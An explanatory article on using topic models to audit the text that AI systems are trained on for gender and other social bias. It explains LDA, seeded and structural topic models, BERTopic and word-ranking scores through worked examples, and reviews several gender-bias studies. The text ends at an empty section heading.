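# Using topic models to find social bias in the text that AI systems are trained on

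## How a topic model summarises a corpus

A topic model is an algorithm that sorts the vocabulary of a large collection of texts, called a corpus, into groups of words that tend to occur together. The researcher first divides the corpus into documents, which may be articles, tweets or sometimes single sentences. From several thousand news reports, the model might produce one group with "tax", "budget" and "billion" near the top and another with "film", "music" and "actor", without being given these subjects in advance. Political scientists and literary scholars use topic models to get an overview of texts that they cannot read in full. A smaller body of work applies them to the text from which AI language systems learn, to find out how that text portrays women and men, religions, ethnic groups and political camps.

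Anyone who audits a training corpus needs a summary, because the corpora are far too large to read. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents a public collection of web pages for training language models. The web snapshots behind it contained 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) after a first removal of duplicates. Reading them at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take more than a hundred thousand years. Even much smaller corpora are too large to read closely. In *Semi-Supervised Topic Modeling for Gender Bias Discovery in English and Swedish*, Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2020) had 100,000 English news and magazine articles, some 58 million words. They argued that a quantitative method should shrink the corpus to a readable size and that people should then interpret the result.

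Developers also have a legal reason to audit their training text. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, note that regulations such as the European Union's AI Act require developers to identify and mitigate bias against protected groups in their data, but that practical guidance on doing so for text is lacking. When they fine-tuned language models on cleaned-up text, the models did not consistently do better on bias benchmarks. An audit can therefore find a skew in the text, but whether a model inherits it needs a separate test.

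### Frequency skew and association skew

"Bias" in a corpus can mean two things. In frequency skew, one group appears more often than another, or one view more often than its opposite. In association skew, the groups appear alongside different subjects and descriptions. Görge and colleagues make much the same distinction when they say that plain counts of group words measure "representation bias", while patterns of co-occurrence between groups and concepts reveal implicit stereotypes.

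FineWeb has both a frequency skew and an association skew. In a random sample of about 10 billion tokens, the word "man" appears far more often than "woman". To measure the association skew, the FineWeb team collected the documents that contain each word and scored the other words in them by TF-IDF, which is high when a word is common in a document but rare in the whole corpus. "Woman" was more strongly associated with "love", "dating" and "family", and "man" with "god" and "good". These are differences of degree. "Dating" scored 0.015 in documents containing "woman" and 0.009 in documents containing "man", and "police" and "said" were associated with both.

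A corpus can have frequency skew without association skew, and vice versa. For example, it could contain "he" and "she" in equal numbers but use "she" only in passages about kitchens. An auditor can measure frequency skew by counting the words on a list of group words. Association skew is harder to measure because there is no limit to the things a group might be associated with. Devinney and colleagues point out that a strict mathematical definition of bias lets an auditor confirm or rule out only the features written into the definition. A topic model first sorts the words into subjects, so the auditor can then look for groups in subjects that nobody thought to check.

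### Latent Dirichlet allocation

The standard topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan (2003) introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation*. LDA reduces each document to a bag of words, a record of which words occur in it and how often. Because this record leaves out word order, "the nurse thanked the doctor" and "the doctor thanked the nurse" become identical. This is a loss for a study of bias, because the record doesn't show who does what to whom.

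LDA describes the bags with two sets of probabilities. Each document has a mix of topics, say 70 per cent one topic and 30 per cent another. Each topic has a probability for every word in the vocabulary, though readers normally see only the few most probable words. LDA links the two sets through an imaginary process for producing documents, which isn't meant to describe how people write. The process first draws a document's mix of topics from a Dirichlet distribution (a probability distribution over possible mixes). Then, for each word position, it picks a topic at random according to the mix, and a word at random according to that topic. The process is useful because it can be run in reverse, starting from the documents and inferring which topics and mixes would make them likely.

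A topic model produces statistical patterns, which are themes only if a person recognises them as such. Blei and colleagues wrote that "we make no epistemological claims regarding these latent variables" beyond their usefulness for representing distributions over words. Their own example supports this caution. They fitted 100 topics to 16,000 newswire articles and named some of the topics. In the one they named "Children", "women" is the second most probable word and "men" the twelfth, which looks like something a gender audit could use. The name "Education" fits most of the words in another topic, which begins with "school", "students" and "teachers", but it does not fit "Haiti" or the names of two Haitian presidents of the 1980s, "Manigat" and "Namphy".

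Inferring the topics exactly from the text is computationally intractable, so every implementation approximates. Blei and colleagues used variational inference, which replaces the exact distribution with a simpler one, fitted as closely to it as possible. Devinney and colleagues, like many others, used Gibbs sampling, which Griffiths and Steyvers applied to LDA in 2004 and which is easier to follow by hand. It starts by assigning every word in the corpus a random topic. It then goes through the words one at a time, removes each word's current topic, calculates how well each topic fits the word given the topics of all the other words, and draws a new topic at random with probability proportional to that fit. After many passes, the assignments settle into a stable pattern, and counting them gives the probabilities of words in each topic and of topics in each document.

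Andrzejewski and Zhu (2009), in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation with Topic-in-Set Knowledge*, write the rule for one word as a product of two fractions. In slightly simpler notation, the probability that word w in document d goes to topic v is

P(v) ∝ (n(d,v) + α) / (n(d) + Tα) × (n(v,w) + β) / (n(v) + Wβ)

Here n(d,v) is the number of words in the document that currently belong to topic v, and n(d) is the number of words in the document. Across the whole corpus, n(v,w) is the number of times that word w belongs to topic v, and n(v) is the number of words in that topic. All four counts leave out the occurrence under consideration. T is the number of topics and W is the size of the vocabulary. The constants α and β come from the Dirichlet distributions and keep every probability above zero. The first fraction is large for topics that already appear in the document, and the second is large for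 topics that already include the word.

Take a corpus of four three-word documents and a model with two topics, A and B. Partway through a run, the assignments might stand like this:

| Document | Words and their current topics |
|---|---|
| 1 | she (A), home (A), family (B) |
| 2 | she (A), family (A), home (A) |
| 3 | he (B), goal (B), match (B) |
| 4 | she (A), goal (B), match (B) |

The sampler has reached "she" in document 4. α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, as in Andrzejewski and Zhu's experiments, and the vocabulary has six distinct words. Without this "she", document 4 has no words in topic A and two in topic B. Across the corpus, topic A has five words, two of them "she", and topic B has six, none of them "she".

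For A, the first fraction is 0.5/3 and the second is 2.1/5.6, which gives a product of 0.0625. For B, they are 2.5/3 and 0.1/6.6, which gives 0.0126. Scaling the products to add up to one gives an 83 per cent chance of A and a 17 per cent chance of B. The other words in the document favour B, but the topic assignments of "she" elsewhere favour A more strongly. If the draw gives A and the next few words keep their topics, the same calculation gives "family" in document 1 a 98 per cent chance of moving from B to A when the sampler returns to it.

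If it does, the top words of A are "she", "home" and "family", and those of B are "goal", "match" and "he". A reader would conclude that the corpus associates women with the home and men with sport. Yet "he" and "she" each appear with "goal" and "match" exactly once. The word lists omit the woman at the match, and only the topic mix for document 4, which is still about three-eighths topic A, reflects her presence. Women are also mentioned three times as often as men in this corpus, even though the lists tie them to the home. A corpus of twelve words exaggerates the effect, but the mechanism is the same in a full-sized one.

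### Seeds, attributes and embeddings

Plain LDA may spread the words for a group over many topics or bury them in topics about something else. Andrzejewski and Zhu's seeded LDA lets the researcher tie chosen words to chosen topics before fitting, through a small change to the sampling rule. In the strict version, every other topic gets probability zero for those words. In the softer version, the weight of each other topic is multiplied by 1 − η, where η runs from zero (no constraint) to one (the strict version). In the toy corpus, tying "she" to topic A with η at 0.95 would raise the chance of A from 83 to 99 per cent. Andrzejewski and Zhu tried the strict version on about 9,000 abstracts on yeast biology, with four seed words for the process by which cells build proteins. Plain LDA had scattered the seeds over three topics, two of them slightly off the subject. Seeded LDA gathered them into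 one topic, with more words that a biologist judged relevant. Seeding also worked for United Kingdom place names in a newswire corpus, where three seeded topics split into business, cricket and football. It mostly failed for the United States, Germany and China, where the seeded topics filled up with unrelated material, often about other sports. Andrzejewski and Zhu suspect that the method struggles when the target concept is not prevalent in the text, which would make it less useful for studying groups that a corpus rarely mentions. In an audit, the seeds would be words such as "she", "woman" and "girl". The evidence would be the other words that join them in the topic, since the researcher put the seeds there.

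LDA assumes that the same process produced every document, whoever wrote it. The structural topic model, described in *Structural Topic Models for Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Roberts, Stewart and colleagues, 2014), instead lets a topic's prevalence, meaning its share of a document, depend on the document's attributes. It estimates this relationship by regression, together with the topics. A second set of attributes can change the wording within a topic. For example, Democrats and Republicans might both discuss taxation but use the word "estate" at different rates. One survey experiment in the paper encouraged some respondents to worry about immigration and others only to think about it. A topic of jobs, crime and welfare made up a larger share of the answers in the group encouraged to worry, by 28 percentage points (90 per cent interval 23 to 33). Fitting LDA first and comparing the groups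 afterwards often recovers an effect of about the right size, but the estimates varied much more in the paper's simulations. Seeding relates topics to the people named in a text, whereas the structural model can relate them to the people who wrote or labelled it. In an audit, the attribute might be the dialect of a tweet or the label that an annotator gave it.

*BERTopic* (Grootendorst, 2022) finds topics by clustering documents rather than modelling how they were generated. A pre-trained language model first turns each document into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A second algorithm compresses these lists to fewer dimensions, and a third finds dense clusters among them, leaving stray documents out. BERTopic then joins the documents in each cluster into one text and picks out words that are frequent there but uncommon in other clusters.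 The embeddings take account of context, which a bag of words cannot. However, each document belongs to a single topic, so an article on a minister's budget and her children must be assigned to one or the other. Grootendorst lists this as a weakness and suggests splitting documents into sentences or paragraphs, or treating the clustering algorithm's probabilities as a rough mix of topics. Auditors may also be misled because the summary omits documents outside the clusters, and because the embedding model's measure of similarity may reflect skews in its own training corpus.

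In more recent methods, a large language model reads a sample of the documents, proposes topics as short phrases, and then assigns the remaining documents to those topics.

### From raw text to a comparison of groups

Most audits follow the same sequence: clean the text, choose the number of topics, fit the model, list the top words, label the topics and compare groups. Two studies from 2020 show how much of this the researcher decides. Devinney and colleagues looked for gender differences in English and Swedish news and in a corpus of LGBTQ+ web pages. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) uses a dataset of tweets that human annotators had marked as hateful, abusive, spam or normal, and adds an estimate of the probability that each tweet was in African-American English.

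| Step | What people decide | Devinney and colleagues | Davidson and Bhattacharya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the text | What to remove; what counts as a document | Removed common function words but kept "he", "she", "they" and "not"; one sentence per document | Removed spam, duplicates and words found in fewer than five tweets; one tweet per document |
| Choose the number of topics | The number itself | 15, after trials with 5, 10 and 20 | 30, after trials between 10 and 60 |
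| Fit the model | Type of model, seed words or attributes, settings; the rest is automatic | Seeded LDA, with feminine, masculine and neutral seeds | Structural topic model, with dialect and abuse label as attributes |
| List top words | How many, and by which score | 50 per topic, with a closer look at the first 20 | The most strongly associated words, plus the ten tweets with the largest share of the topic |
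| Label the topics | Nearly everything | Three authors together, then each alone | Two authors separately, then by agreement |
| Compare groups | Which groups, and how | The three seeded topics side by side | Regression of topic share on dialect and abuse label |

Cleaning the text can remove evidence of bias. Standard lists of stop words (function words such as "the" and "of" that researchers routinely delete) include pronouns, so Devinney and colleagues had to alter theirs to keep "he" and "she" in the corpus. Davidson and Bhattacharya removed rare terms using a threshold of five tweets, which cut 57,392 of 65,961 distinct terms. The remaining terms still covered about 90 per cent of the running text, so the loss hardly matters for the main themes, but the removed terms could easily include an unusual slur or the name of a small community. The choice of document also matters, because it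 determines how close two words must be to count as occurring together. Devinney and colleagues tried paragraphs and blocks of 25, 50 and 100 words before settling on sentences, which gave what they called the "crispest" topics.

Roberts and colleagues say that there is no right number of topics, since a larger number only gives a finer-grained view. Davidson and Bhattacharya scored their candidate models on four measures, but none was best on all four, so they chose 30 topics as a compromise and also checked that choice by reading. Devinney and colleagues relied on reading alone. With 5 or 10 topics, separate themes merged, and with 20, too many topics had no theme that they could identify.

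Fitting is the most automated step, but someone still has to set α, β, the number of passes and the random seed, which fixes the algorithm's random choices. Devinney and colleagues used the seed 194582 throughout. The same seed appears in the example script on the software page for *Latent Dirichlet Allocation with Topic-in-Set Knowledge*, and there is no reason related to gender or news to prefer it to any other.

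Labelling is the step that requires the most judgement. Davidson and Bhattacharya could agree on names for 23 of their 30 topics and found the other seven less intelligible, which they describe as typical. A label can also be accurate but miss what an auditor most wants to know. Pew Research Center's *Interpreting and validating topic models* describes a topic about money in survey answers on what gives life meaning. When staff read a sample of those answers, 77 per cent mentioned money in a positive light and 23 per cent in a neutral or negative one. The model could not separate them, because people used much the same words for having money as for lacking it. Likewise, if a topic joins a religion to "war" or a minority to "police", an auditor has to read the documents behind it to learn how they portray that group.

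The final comparison depends on the model. Researchers compare word lists if they use seeded topics and topic shares if they use a structural topic model. With plain LDA, they look for the topics in which the words for each group rank high. Devinney and colleagues also counted every seed word in the corpora directly. Word lists cannot replace that count because the probabilities within a topic add up to one whether a group fills half the corpus or a hundredth of it. Comparing the top words of a feminine and a masculine topic therefore does not show whether one gender is mentioned more often.

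## What the ranking of words reveals and conceals

Readers usually see only ten to thirty of the words in a topic, selected by some measure of salience. Researchers have proposed several such measures, and two of them can give quite different impressions of the same topic.

An invented corpus of 1,000,000 words contains "he" 20,000 times and "she" 8,000 times, a frequency skew of 2.5 to 1. A topic model finds a large topic about politics and a small one about family, and the remaining text counts as a third topic.

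| Topic | All words | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 100,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| Family | 20,000 | 500 | 800 |
| Everything else | 880,000 | 15,500 | 5,600 |
| Whole corpus | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 8,000 |

### Probability and lift

The simplest score is a word's probability within the topic. Leaving aside the small constants that LDA adds, this is the number of times the word occurs in the topic, n(t,w), divided by the number of words in the topic, n(t):

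p(w|t) = n(t,w) / n(t)

In the politics topic, "he" ranks higher than "she", with a probability of 0.04 against 0.016. "He" is therefore 2.5 times as probable as "she", the same ratio as in the corpus. In the family topic, "she" ranks higher, with a probability of 0.04 against 0.025 for "he".

This ranking puts common words at the top of many lists, which can hide what a topic is about. In *LDAvis*, Sievert and Shirley (2014) fitted 50 topics to messages from 20 internet discussion groups. One topic came mostly from the motorcycle group, but readers couldn't have guessed that from its five most probable terms, which were "out", "up" and placeholders for email addresses, one-digit numbers and two-digit numbers.

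Lift deals with common words by dividing a word's probability in the topic by its probability in the whole corpus:

lift(w,t) = p(w|t) / p(w)

A lift of 1 means the word is as common in the topic as anywhere else. *On Estimation and Selection for Topic Models* (Taddy, 2011) used lift to list the top phrases in restaurant reviews and US congressional speech. The top phrases in one review topic are all about Mexican food.

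In the invented corpus, "he" has a lift of 0.04/0.02 = 2 in politics, and "she" has a lift of 0.016/0.008 = 2. A ranking by lift puts them level, although "he" is 2.5 times as common in the topic. The ratio between two words' lifts is their ratio in the topic divided by their ratio in the corpus, so if a topic merely repeats the skew of the whole corpus, the skew cancels out. The tie correctly shows that neither pronoun is more strongly associated with politics than the other. But lift measures only association skew, so the tie does not mean that politics coverage mentions men and women equally.

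The family topic misleads in the other direction. "She" has a lift of 5 there and "he" only 1.25, so a word picked at random from the topic is five times as likely to be "she" as a word picked at random from the corpus. But the topic makes up only 2 per cent of the text and contains 800 of the 8,000 occurrences of "she", or 10 per cent. Twice as many fall in politics. The high lift therefore doesn't mean that a passage about a woman is likely to be about her family.

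Studies of bias sometimes build the same division into their own measures. In *Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes*, Gala, Khursheed and colleagues (2020) scored the stock characters and plots of fiction by gender. For each trope, they took the female share of the gendered words in its description and examples, then divided it by the female share in the whole dataset, which was 0.32. A trope with 32 female words for every 68 male ones therefore gets a ratio of 1, even though male words are more than twice as common in it. The politics topic in the invented corpus would also get a ratio of exactly 1. The ratio is a sensible way to find tropes that are unusually female or male, but it can't show how male the collection is overall.

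Lift's second weakness is that it can rank rare words too highly. A word reaches the maximum lift for a topic if it occurs only in that topic, however rarely. That maximum is one divided by the topic's share of the corpus, which is 50 for the family topic. A surname that appears once in a million words, in a family story, would score 50 and rank far above "she" with its 800 occurrences. Sievert and Shirley found lift noisy for this reason. This is a problem for auditors too, because a single document can put the name of a small community at the top of a list. Taddy's list for Congress was less affected because its vocabulary consisted of 1,000 phrases chosen in advance for their partisanship.

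### Two meanings of exclusivity

Exclusivity turns the question round. Instead of asking how much of the topic consists of a word, it asks how much of the word's use falls in the topic:

p(t|w) = n(t,w) / n(w) = lift(w,t) × p(t)

Here p(t) is the topic's share of the corpus. Since p(t) is the same for every word in a topic, exclusivity and lift rank the words in the same order, but exclusivity is much harder to misread. "She" has an exclusivity of 10 per cent in the family topic (5 × 0.02), and both pronouns have 20 per cent in politics.

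The name "exclusivity" is also used for a different calculation. Airoldi and Bischof (2012), in *A Poisson convolution model for characterizing topical content with word frequency*, define it as the word's rate of use in one topic divided by the sum of its rates in all the topics under comparison. This calculation ignores how long each topic is. For "she" and the family topic it gives 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.016 + 0.0064), or 64 per cent, whereas counting occurrences gives 10 per cent. The two methods would agree if the three topics were the same length. Airoldi and Bischof note that getting from p(w|t) to p(t|w) requires the probability of each topic, but they leave it out for LDA because the usual version of the model starts by treating all topics as equally likely. After fitting, however, topics usually differ in length, and in this example politics is five times as long as family. An exclusivity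 figure in a paper therefore needs a note on which calculation produced it.

Airoldi and Bischof don't recommend ranking by exclusivity alone, because words that are rare everywhere can't form the core of a topic. Their FREX score combines frequency and exclusivity. They convert each into a rank between 0 and 1 among all the words of the topic, F for frequency and E for exclusivity, and take a harmonic mean:

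FREX = 1 / (ω/E + (1 − ω)/F)

The weight ω is 0.5 by default. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a good rank on one cannot make up for a poor rank on the other. A word at 0.99 for frequency and 0.50 for exclusivity scores 0.66, compared with 0.75 for an ordinary average.

In a collection of Reuters news stories, the list of most frequent words for a topic on metals trading began with "said", "gold" and "price". The FREX list began with "copper", "aluminium" and "metal". "Price" dropped out because it also appears in neighbouring topics on other markets. Very few of the function words on a standard stop list ranked among the most exclusive words of any topic, so pronouns would tend to disappear from a FREX list too. A FREX list is therefore a better guide than a frequency list to the subject of a topic, but a worse guide to who appears in it. If "he" is missing,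 the most likely reason is that men are mentioned across all the topics.

### Relevance and the choice of λ

Sievert and Shirley's own score, relevance, lets the user choose a point between probability and lift. It is a weighted average of their logarithms, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

relevance(w,t) = λ log p(w|t) + (1 − λ) log lift(w,t)

Words are ranked by probability when λ = 1 and by lift when λ = 0. When Sievert and Shirley lowered λ to one third, the top five words in the motorcycle topic became "oil", "plastic", "pipes", "fluid" and "lights".

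The choice of λ also changes how skewed a topic looks. In the politics topic the two pronouns have equal lift, so the lead of "he" over "she" is λ times log 2.5, which shrinks to zero as λ does. In the family topic the lead of "she" grows from log 1.6 at λ = 1 to log 4 at λ = 0. A user who lowers λ with the slider therefore sees a smaller male lead in politics and a larger female lead in family life, even though the corpus is the same.

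The pronouns' ranks also depend on the other words in the topic. If "minister" occurs 2,000 times in the corpus and 1,500 of those are in the politics topic, its probability in that topic is 0.015 and its lift is 7.5. At λ = 1 the order is "he", "she", "minister". At 0.6 it is "he", "minister", "she", and at one third it is "minister", "he", "she". A real politics topic would have dozens of words like "minister", which would push both pronouns down as λ falls. "She" would drop off the end of a short list before "he" did. At some settings, a reader would therefore see "he" in the politics list but not "she", and might conclude that women hardly figure in the topic, even though "she" accounts for two in seven of its pronouns.

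Sievert and Shirley tested which λ helps people most. They asked 29 colleagues at AT&T Labs to look at five words from each of the 50 topics, ranked with a randomly chosen λ, and to pick which of three discussion groups the words came from. The right answer was the group that had contributed most words to the topic. They did not use expert labels as the right answers because labels based on lists of probable words would have favoured that ranking.

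Seven topics were so easy that everyone got them right. Among topics of middling difficulty, people did best at a λ of about 0.6, with an estimated 70 per cent correct, compared with about 63 per cent near λ = 1 and about 53 per cent near λ = 0. The overall effect of λ was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but there were few participants, and all were research scientists with some knowledge of text mining. The task is a more important limitation for an audit, because recognising that a list of words comes from a motorcycle group only requires naming the subject, and the best λ for that may not be the best for judging how a text treats a group of people.

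All 29 participants misidentified one topic. Most of its words came from the group on Christianity, but everyone chose the group for miscellaneous religion. Moving the slider could not have helped them, because "islam" or "quran" was among the top five words at every value of λ and caught their attention, even though these words came from a minority of the topic's text.

Authors don't always report λ. *Exploring Topic Trends in COVID-19 Research Literature using Non-Negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) sets a good example by reporting that it used 0.5 to weigh probability and lift equally. Readers who rely on software defaults should check them. Sievert and Shirley proposed 0.6 as the default for their program, LDAvis, but the browser code that many web displays load starts the slider at 1, which ranks by probability alone. The footnote under the chart also omits the logarithms from the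 formula. Without them, lift outweighs probability, because lifts are often above 1 and probabilities are small fractions. At λ = 0.6, the footnote's formula would put "minister" first in the politics list, where the correct formula puts "he".

### Saliency and the opening panel of pyLDAvis

pyLDAvis is the version of LDAvis for the programming language Python. Before the user selects a topic, its chart is headed "Top-30 Most Salient Terms". The score behind this panel is saliency, which Chuang, Manning and Heer (2012), in *Termite*, proposed for choosing the words in a large table of topics. Once the user clicks on a topic, the program switches to relevance. Saliency gives each word one value for the whole model, so the opening panel shows which words separate the topics from one another, but not which topic any of them belongs to.

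The calculation has two steps. The first is a word's distinctiveness, which measures how far its spread over the topics departs from the spread of the text as a whole:

distinctiveness(w) = Σ p(t|w) × log( p(t|w) / p(t) ), summed over all topics t

saliency(w) = p(w) × distinctiveness(w)

A word spread over the topics in proportion to their size has a distinctiveness of zero, since seeing it gives no clue to the topic. Saliency multiplies distinctiveness by p(w), which keeps very rare words from dominating the ranking. In a model of 372 abstracts on data visualisation, Chuang and colleagues found that ranking words by saliency put "tree", "context" and "networks" above more frequent but less informative words such as "based", "paper" and "approach". They supported the measure with examples like this one and comments from users in their own group, but did not run a controlled test.

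In the invented corpus, using natural logarithms, the sums are:

distinctiveness("he") = 0.2 log 2 + 0.025 log 1.25 + 0.775 log 0.881 = 0.046

distinctiveness("she") = 0.2 log 2 + 0.1 log 5 + 0.7 log 0.795 = 0.139

Multiplying by the word frequencies, 0.02 and 0.008, gives a saliency of about 0.0009 for "he" and 0.0011 for "she". "She" ranks higher even though "he" is 2.5 times as common. The politics term is the same for both words. The difference comes mainly from the family topic, which adds 0.161 to the sum for "she" and only 0.006 to the sum for "he". A tenth of the uses of "she" belong to that topic, and they are enough to make it the more salient of the two pronouns in the corpus.

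The actual panel would show the opposite order. To calculate p(t|w) for this score, the source code in the pyLDAvis documentation divides the word's probability in one topic by the sum of its probabilities in all topics, as Airoldi and Bischof do, without weighting the topics by size. It then compares the result with topic shares that do reflect size. With the same counts, this gives about 0.026 for "he" and 0.018 for "she". The chart's footnote gives Chuang and colleagues' formula, so users would have to read the code to learn of the change. The program does take topic size into account elsewhere. When the user points at "she", the areas of the topic circles change to show where its occurrences fall, with 10 per cent in the family topic.

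Some papers also use the phrase "most salient terms" where it can't refer to this score. Gala and colleagues use it as the heading for their lists of words by topic, without naming the score that produced them. Saliency ranks words once for the whole model, so it could not by itself have given each topic its own order. The lists may be ordered by probability or by something else, so readers can't tell how common the listed words are.

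### Class-based tf-idf in BERTopic

BERTopic, which forms its topics by clustering documents, chooses the top words of each cluster by what Grootendorst calls class-based tf-idf:

W(w,c) = tf(w,c) × log(1 + A / tf(w))

The first factor is the frequency of the word in cluster c. In the second, tf(w) is the word's frequency across all clusters and A is the average number of words per cluster, so the factor is larger for words that are rare overall. The code on BERTopic's *c-TF-IDF* documentation page also divides the first factor by the length of the cluster, which turns it into p(w|t) but doesn't change the order of words within a cluster.

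The score falls between probability and lift, closer to one or the other depending on the number of clusters. With a few large clusters, A is much bigger than the frequency of most words, so the logarithm changes slowly and the ranking stays close to the ranking by probability. With many small clusters, A is smaller than the frequency of a common word, so the logarithm is roughly A / tf(w) and the score behaves like lift. The table treats the topics of the invented corpus as clusters, first with the 880,000 other words in a single cluster and then with those words split into 98 clusters. The politics and family clusters are the same in both cases. Because relevance is a logarithm, the table converts differences in relevance back into ratios.

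| Score | Politics: "he" relative to "she" | Family: "she" relative to "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (relevance at λ = 1) | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| BERTopic, 3 clusters | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Relevance at λ = 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| BERTopic, 100 clusters | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| Lift (relevance at λ = 0) | 1.0 | 4.0 |

Dividing the unrelated text more finely raises the lead of "she" in the family cluster from 2.1 to 3.2 and cuts the lead of "he" in the politics cluster from 1.9 to 1.25. Only A changes, and the pronoun counts in both clusters stay the same.

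BERTopic has optional settings that further alter the ranking. One takes the square root of the first factor to reduce the weight of frequent words, which would cut the lead of "he" in politics from 1.9 to 1.2 with three clusters. Another, by default, doubles the second factor for words on a list the user supplies. If an auditor put "she" on that list but forgot "he", "she" would overtake "he" in the politics topic.

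### Ranked places on a map

All these scores still reduce a topic to a short list, and it is hard to judge what the list leaves out because nobody can take in thousands of word probabilities at a glance. Schmidt (2013), in *Words Alone*, got round this by fitting LDA to positions from nineteenth-century American ships' logs, so that a map could show an entire topic at once. Each voyage served as a document, and each day's latitude and longitude, to a tenth of a degree, served as a word, so a ship that spent two days in Boston produced the same word twice. The data included about 11,000 voyages and 600,000 daily positions. Apart from the ten most common points, the frequencies of the positions followed roughly the same pattern as those of words in ordinary text.

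Schmidt fitted nine topics and mapped the full distribution of each in black, with its ten most frequent points in red. Schmidt added the red points after making the first maps in 2012, as *How not to topic model* (2013) explains. The red points summarised the topics badly. One topic traced the whole voyage home from Calcutta and Bombay, but nearly all its top points lay in the Straits of Malacca. Another stretched from New York to Rio de Janeiro, but its top ten suggested a topic about the Gulf of Mexico. Ports where ships stayed for a long time could dominate a list without showing the routes that linked the topic's points.

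The worst case was a topic that combined two unrelated activities, whaling in the Pacific and shipping between the eastern United States and England. Seven of its top ten points were on the Atlantic route and none were in the whaling grounds, although whaling made up a substantial part of the topic. Schmidt admits that the list alone might have led to the label "transatlantic shipping". A social group in a text corpus could be missing from a topic's top ten words in the same way, if its vocabulary is so varied that no single word ranks high enough.

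Schmidt calls the ships an extreme test and expects LDA to work better on language, which it was designed for. The model also used default settings, and a version with 25 topics did separate several whaling grounds. The maps therefore show that a word list can look coherent when its topic is not, but they don't show how often this happens. Schmidt also found this problem in text.

That second test used 125 topics and about 3,500 articles from *PMLA*, a journal of literary scholarship. The top words of one topic included "grant", "state", "twain" and "language". Schmidt split the topic's words by date, at 1959. The degree abbreviations "BS" and "BA" ranked third and fourth in the earlier half but 115th and 570th in the later half, where the leading words were about Mark Twain. Schmidt chose this topic as one of the worst of about 70 in English, but others had similar breaks. An auditor can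 apply the same check to sources instead of dates by listing a topic's top words separately for each newspaper or website. If the lists differ greatly, the combined list may not describe any of the sources.

### What to ask for beside a word list

A reader who sees a word list in an audit should first ask which score ranked the words, and with what settings. Labels like "top words" and "most salient terms" don't provide enough of this information. For relevance, the reader needs the value of λ; for exclusivity, whether the calculation accounts for topic size; and for BERTopic, the number of clusters and any optional weighting.

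The list should also show how often each word occurs in the topic and in the corpus. LDAvis and pyLDAvis draw both counts as bars, but these are often lost when an author copies the words into a table. The report should include counts for words that refer to the groups under study even when those words aren't on the list, since a pronoun may be missing because it is rare in the topic or because it is common everywhere. Corpus counts can be taken directly from the text, but topic counts are estimates that depend on how the model assigned each occurrence.

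Finally, the reader needs each topic's prevalence. Taddy printed it in brackets beside every list of phrases, which takes little space. For the invented corpus, an adequate entry might read "Family, 2 per cent of the corpus, ranked by lift: 'she' 800 of 8,000, 'he' 500 of 20,000." With the matching entry for politics, a reader could see that "she" is unusually common in the family topic but still occurs twice as often in the politics topic.

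## Gendered themes in news, magazines and fiction

Gender is the easiest social category to look for in an English or Swedish corpus because third-person pronouns mark it. Devinney and colleagues point out that neither language marks race or class in this way, and that their method might not work for Finnish, which has no gendered pronouns. Most studies therefore start from pronouns or names. Some record the gender of the people described, and others record that of the people quoted, the speaker, or a publisher's intended readers.

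### Seeded topics in three corpora

In 2020, Devinney and colleagues compared three corpora. Two contained 100,000 mainstream news and magazine articles each, one in English and the other in Swedish. Because mainstream news rarely mentions nonbinary people, the team built the third corpus from about 66,000 English documents (92 million words) by or about LGBTQ+ people. About a third of its text came from LGBTQ+ publications and the LGBTQ+ pages of outlets such as the BBC. The rest came from web searches for combinations of words such as "drag", "politician" and "she".

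Each seeded model had 15 topics, and the researchers tied seed words to three of them: one feminine, one masculine, and one neutral or nonbinary. Their basic seed lists contained only words that define a gender, such as "she", "woman" and "girl". A second set added kinship words such as "mother", "father" and "parent". They kept the two sets apart because kinship seeds alone could pull the feminine topic towards the family. They also fitted one model without seeds to each corpus, for a total of nine models.

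| Corpus | "He" for every "she" | Feminine topic | Masculine topic | Neutral or nonbinary topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English news | 2.53 | Family, relationships, communication | No clear theme | General words |
| Swedish news | 2.58 | Family, relationships, communication | Crime and punishment | Local and international news |
| LGBTQ+ text | 1.26 | Family, relationships, communication | Death and Christianity | Acceptance |

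The ratios come from direct counts of the pronouns (in Swedish, "han" and "hon") and are skewed in all three corpora, though much less in the LGBTQ+ text. In the English news, "he" alone occurs more often than all the feminine seed words together. Nonbinary people hardly appear in either news corpus. The Swedish gender-neutral pronoun "hen" occurs only 1,128 times in 44 million words. "Icke-binär", Swedish for "nonbinary", occurs several dozen times but was counted as zero because the software tagged it as a noun and the seed list had it as an adjective.

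The feminine topics associated women with family. In the English news, the most prominent words were "her", "their", "woman", "family", "tell", "media" and "home". This model used the basic seeds, so the researchers had not introduced the association with family themselves. Adding the kinship seeds changed little, and it did not associate men with family life in the news corpora. The masculine topic in the English news contained many general words, such as "time", "get" and "take", much like the neutral topic. Devinney and colleagues interpret this as a sign that men are the norm in the corpus, so that a person is assumed to be a man unless the writer specifies otherwise. The models without seeds contained only one strongly gendered topic, on politics in the English news, where "he" and "his" had probabilities of 7.2 and 4.2 per cent.

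In the feminine topic for English news, 29 of the 48 top words that were not seeds had an exclusivity of at least 0.5, meaning that the model placed at least half of their occurrences in that topic. The masculine topic had 14 such words out of 46, and the neutral topic 13 out of 47. Devinney and colleagues conclude that family, relationships and communication are very strongly tied to femininity in this corpus. The figures support a weaker claim, because a word can occur mostly in the feminine topic and still be used about men. If none of the other 14 topics is about families, the model may assign the words of a sentence about a man and his children to the feminine one. The top words in the feminine topic include "men" and "son" but not "she", even though "she" was a seed. "She" must be far more common in the news than "son", which is fiftieth on the list, so the model probably placed most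 occurrences of "she" in other topics. Counting how often "family" shares a sentence with "she" and with "he" would test the association directly.

The team had also expected women to be associated with appearance, but did not find this in any of the corpora. The closest word in the English list is "wear", ranked 27th. The team suggests that the corpora may contain few lifestyle articles, but says that finding the cause would take further work.

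### Reading the documents behind a topic

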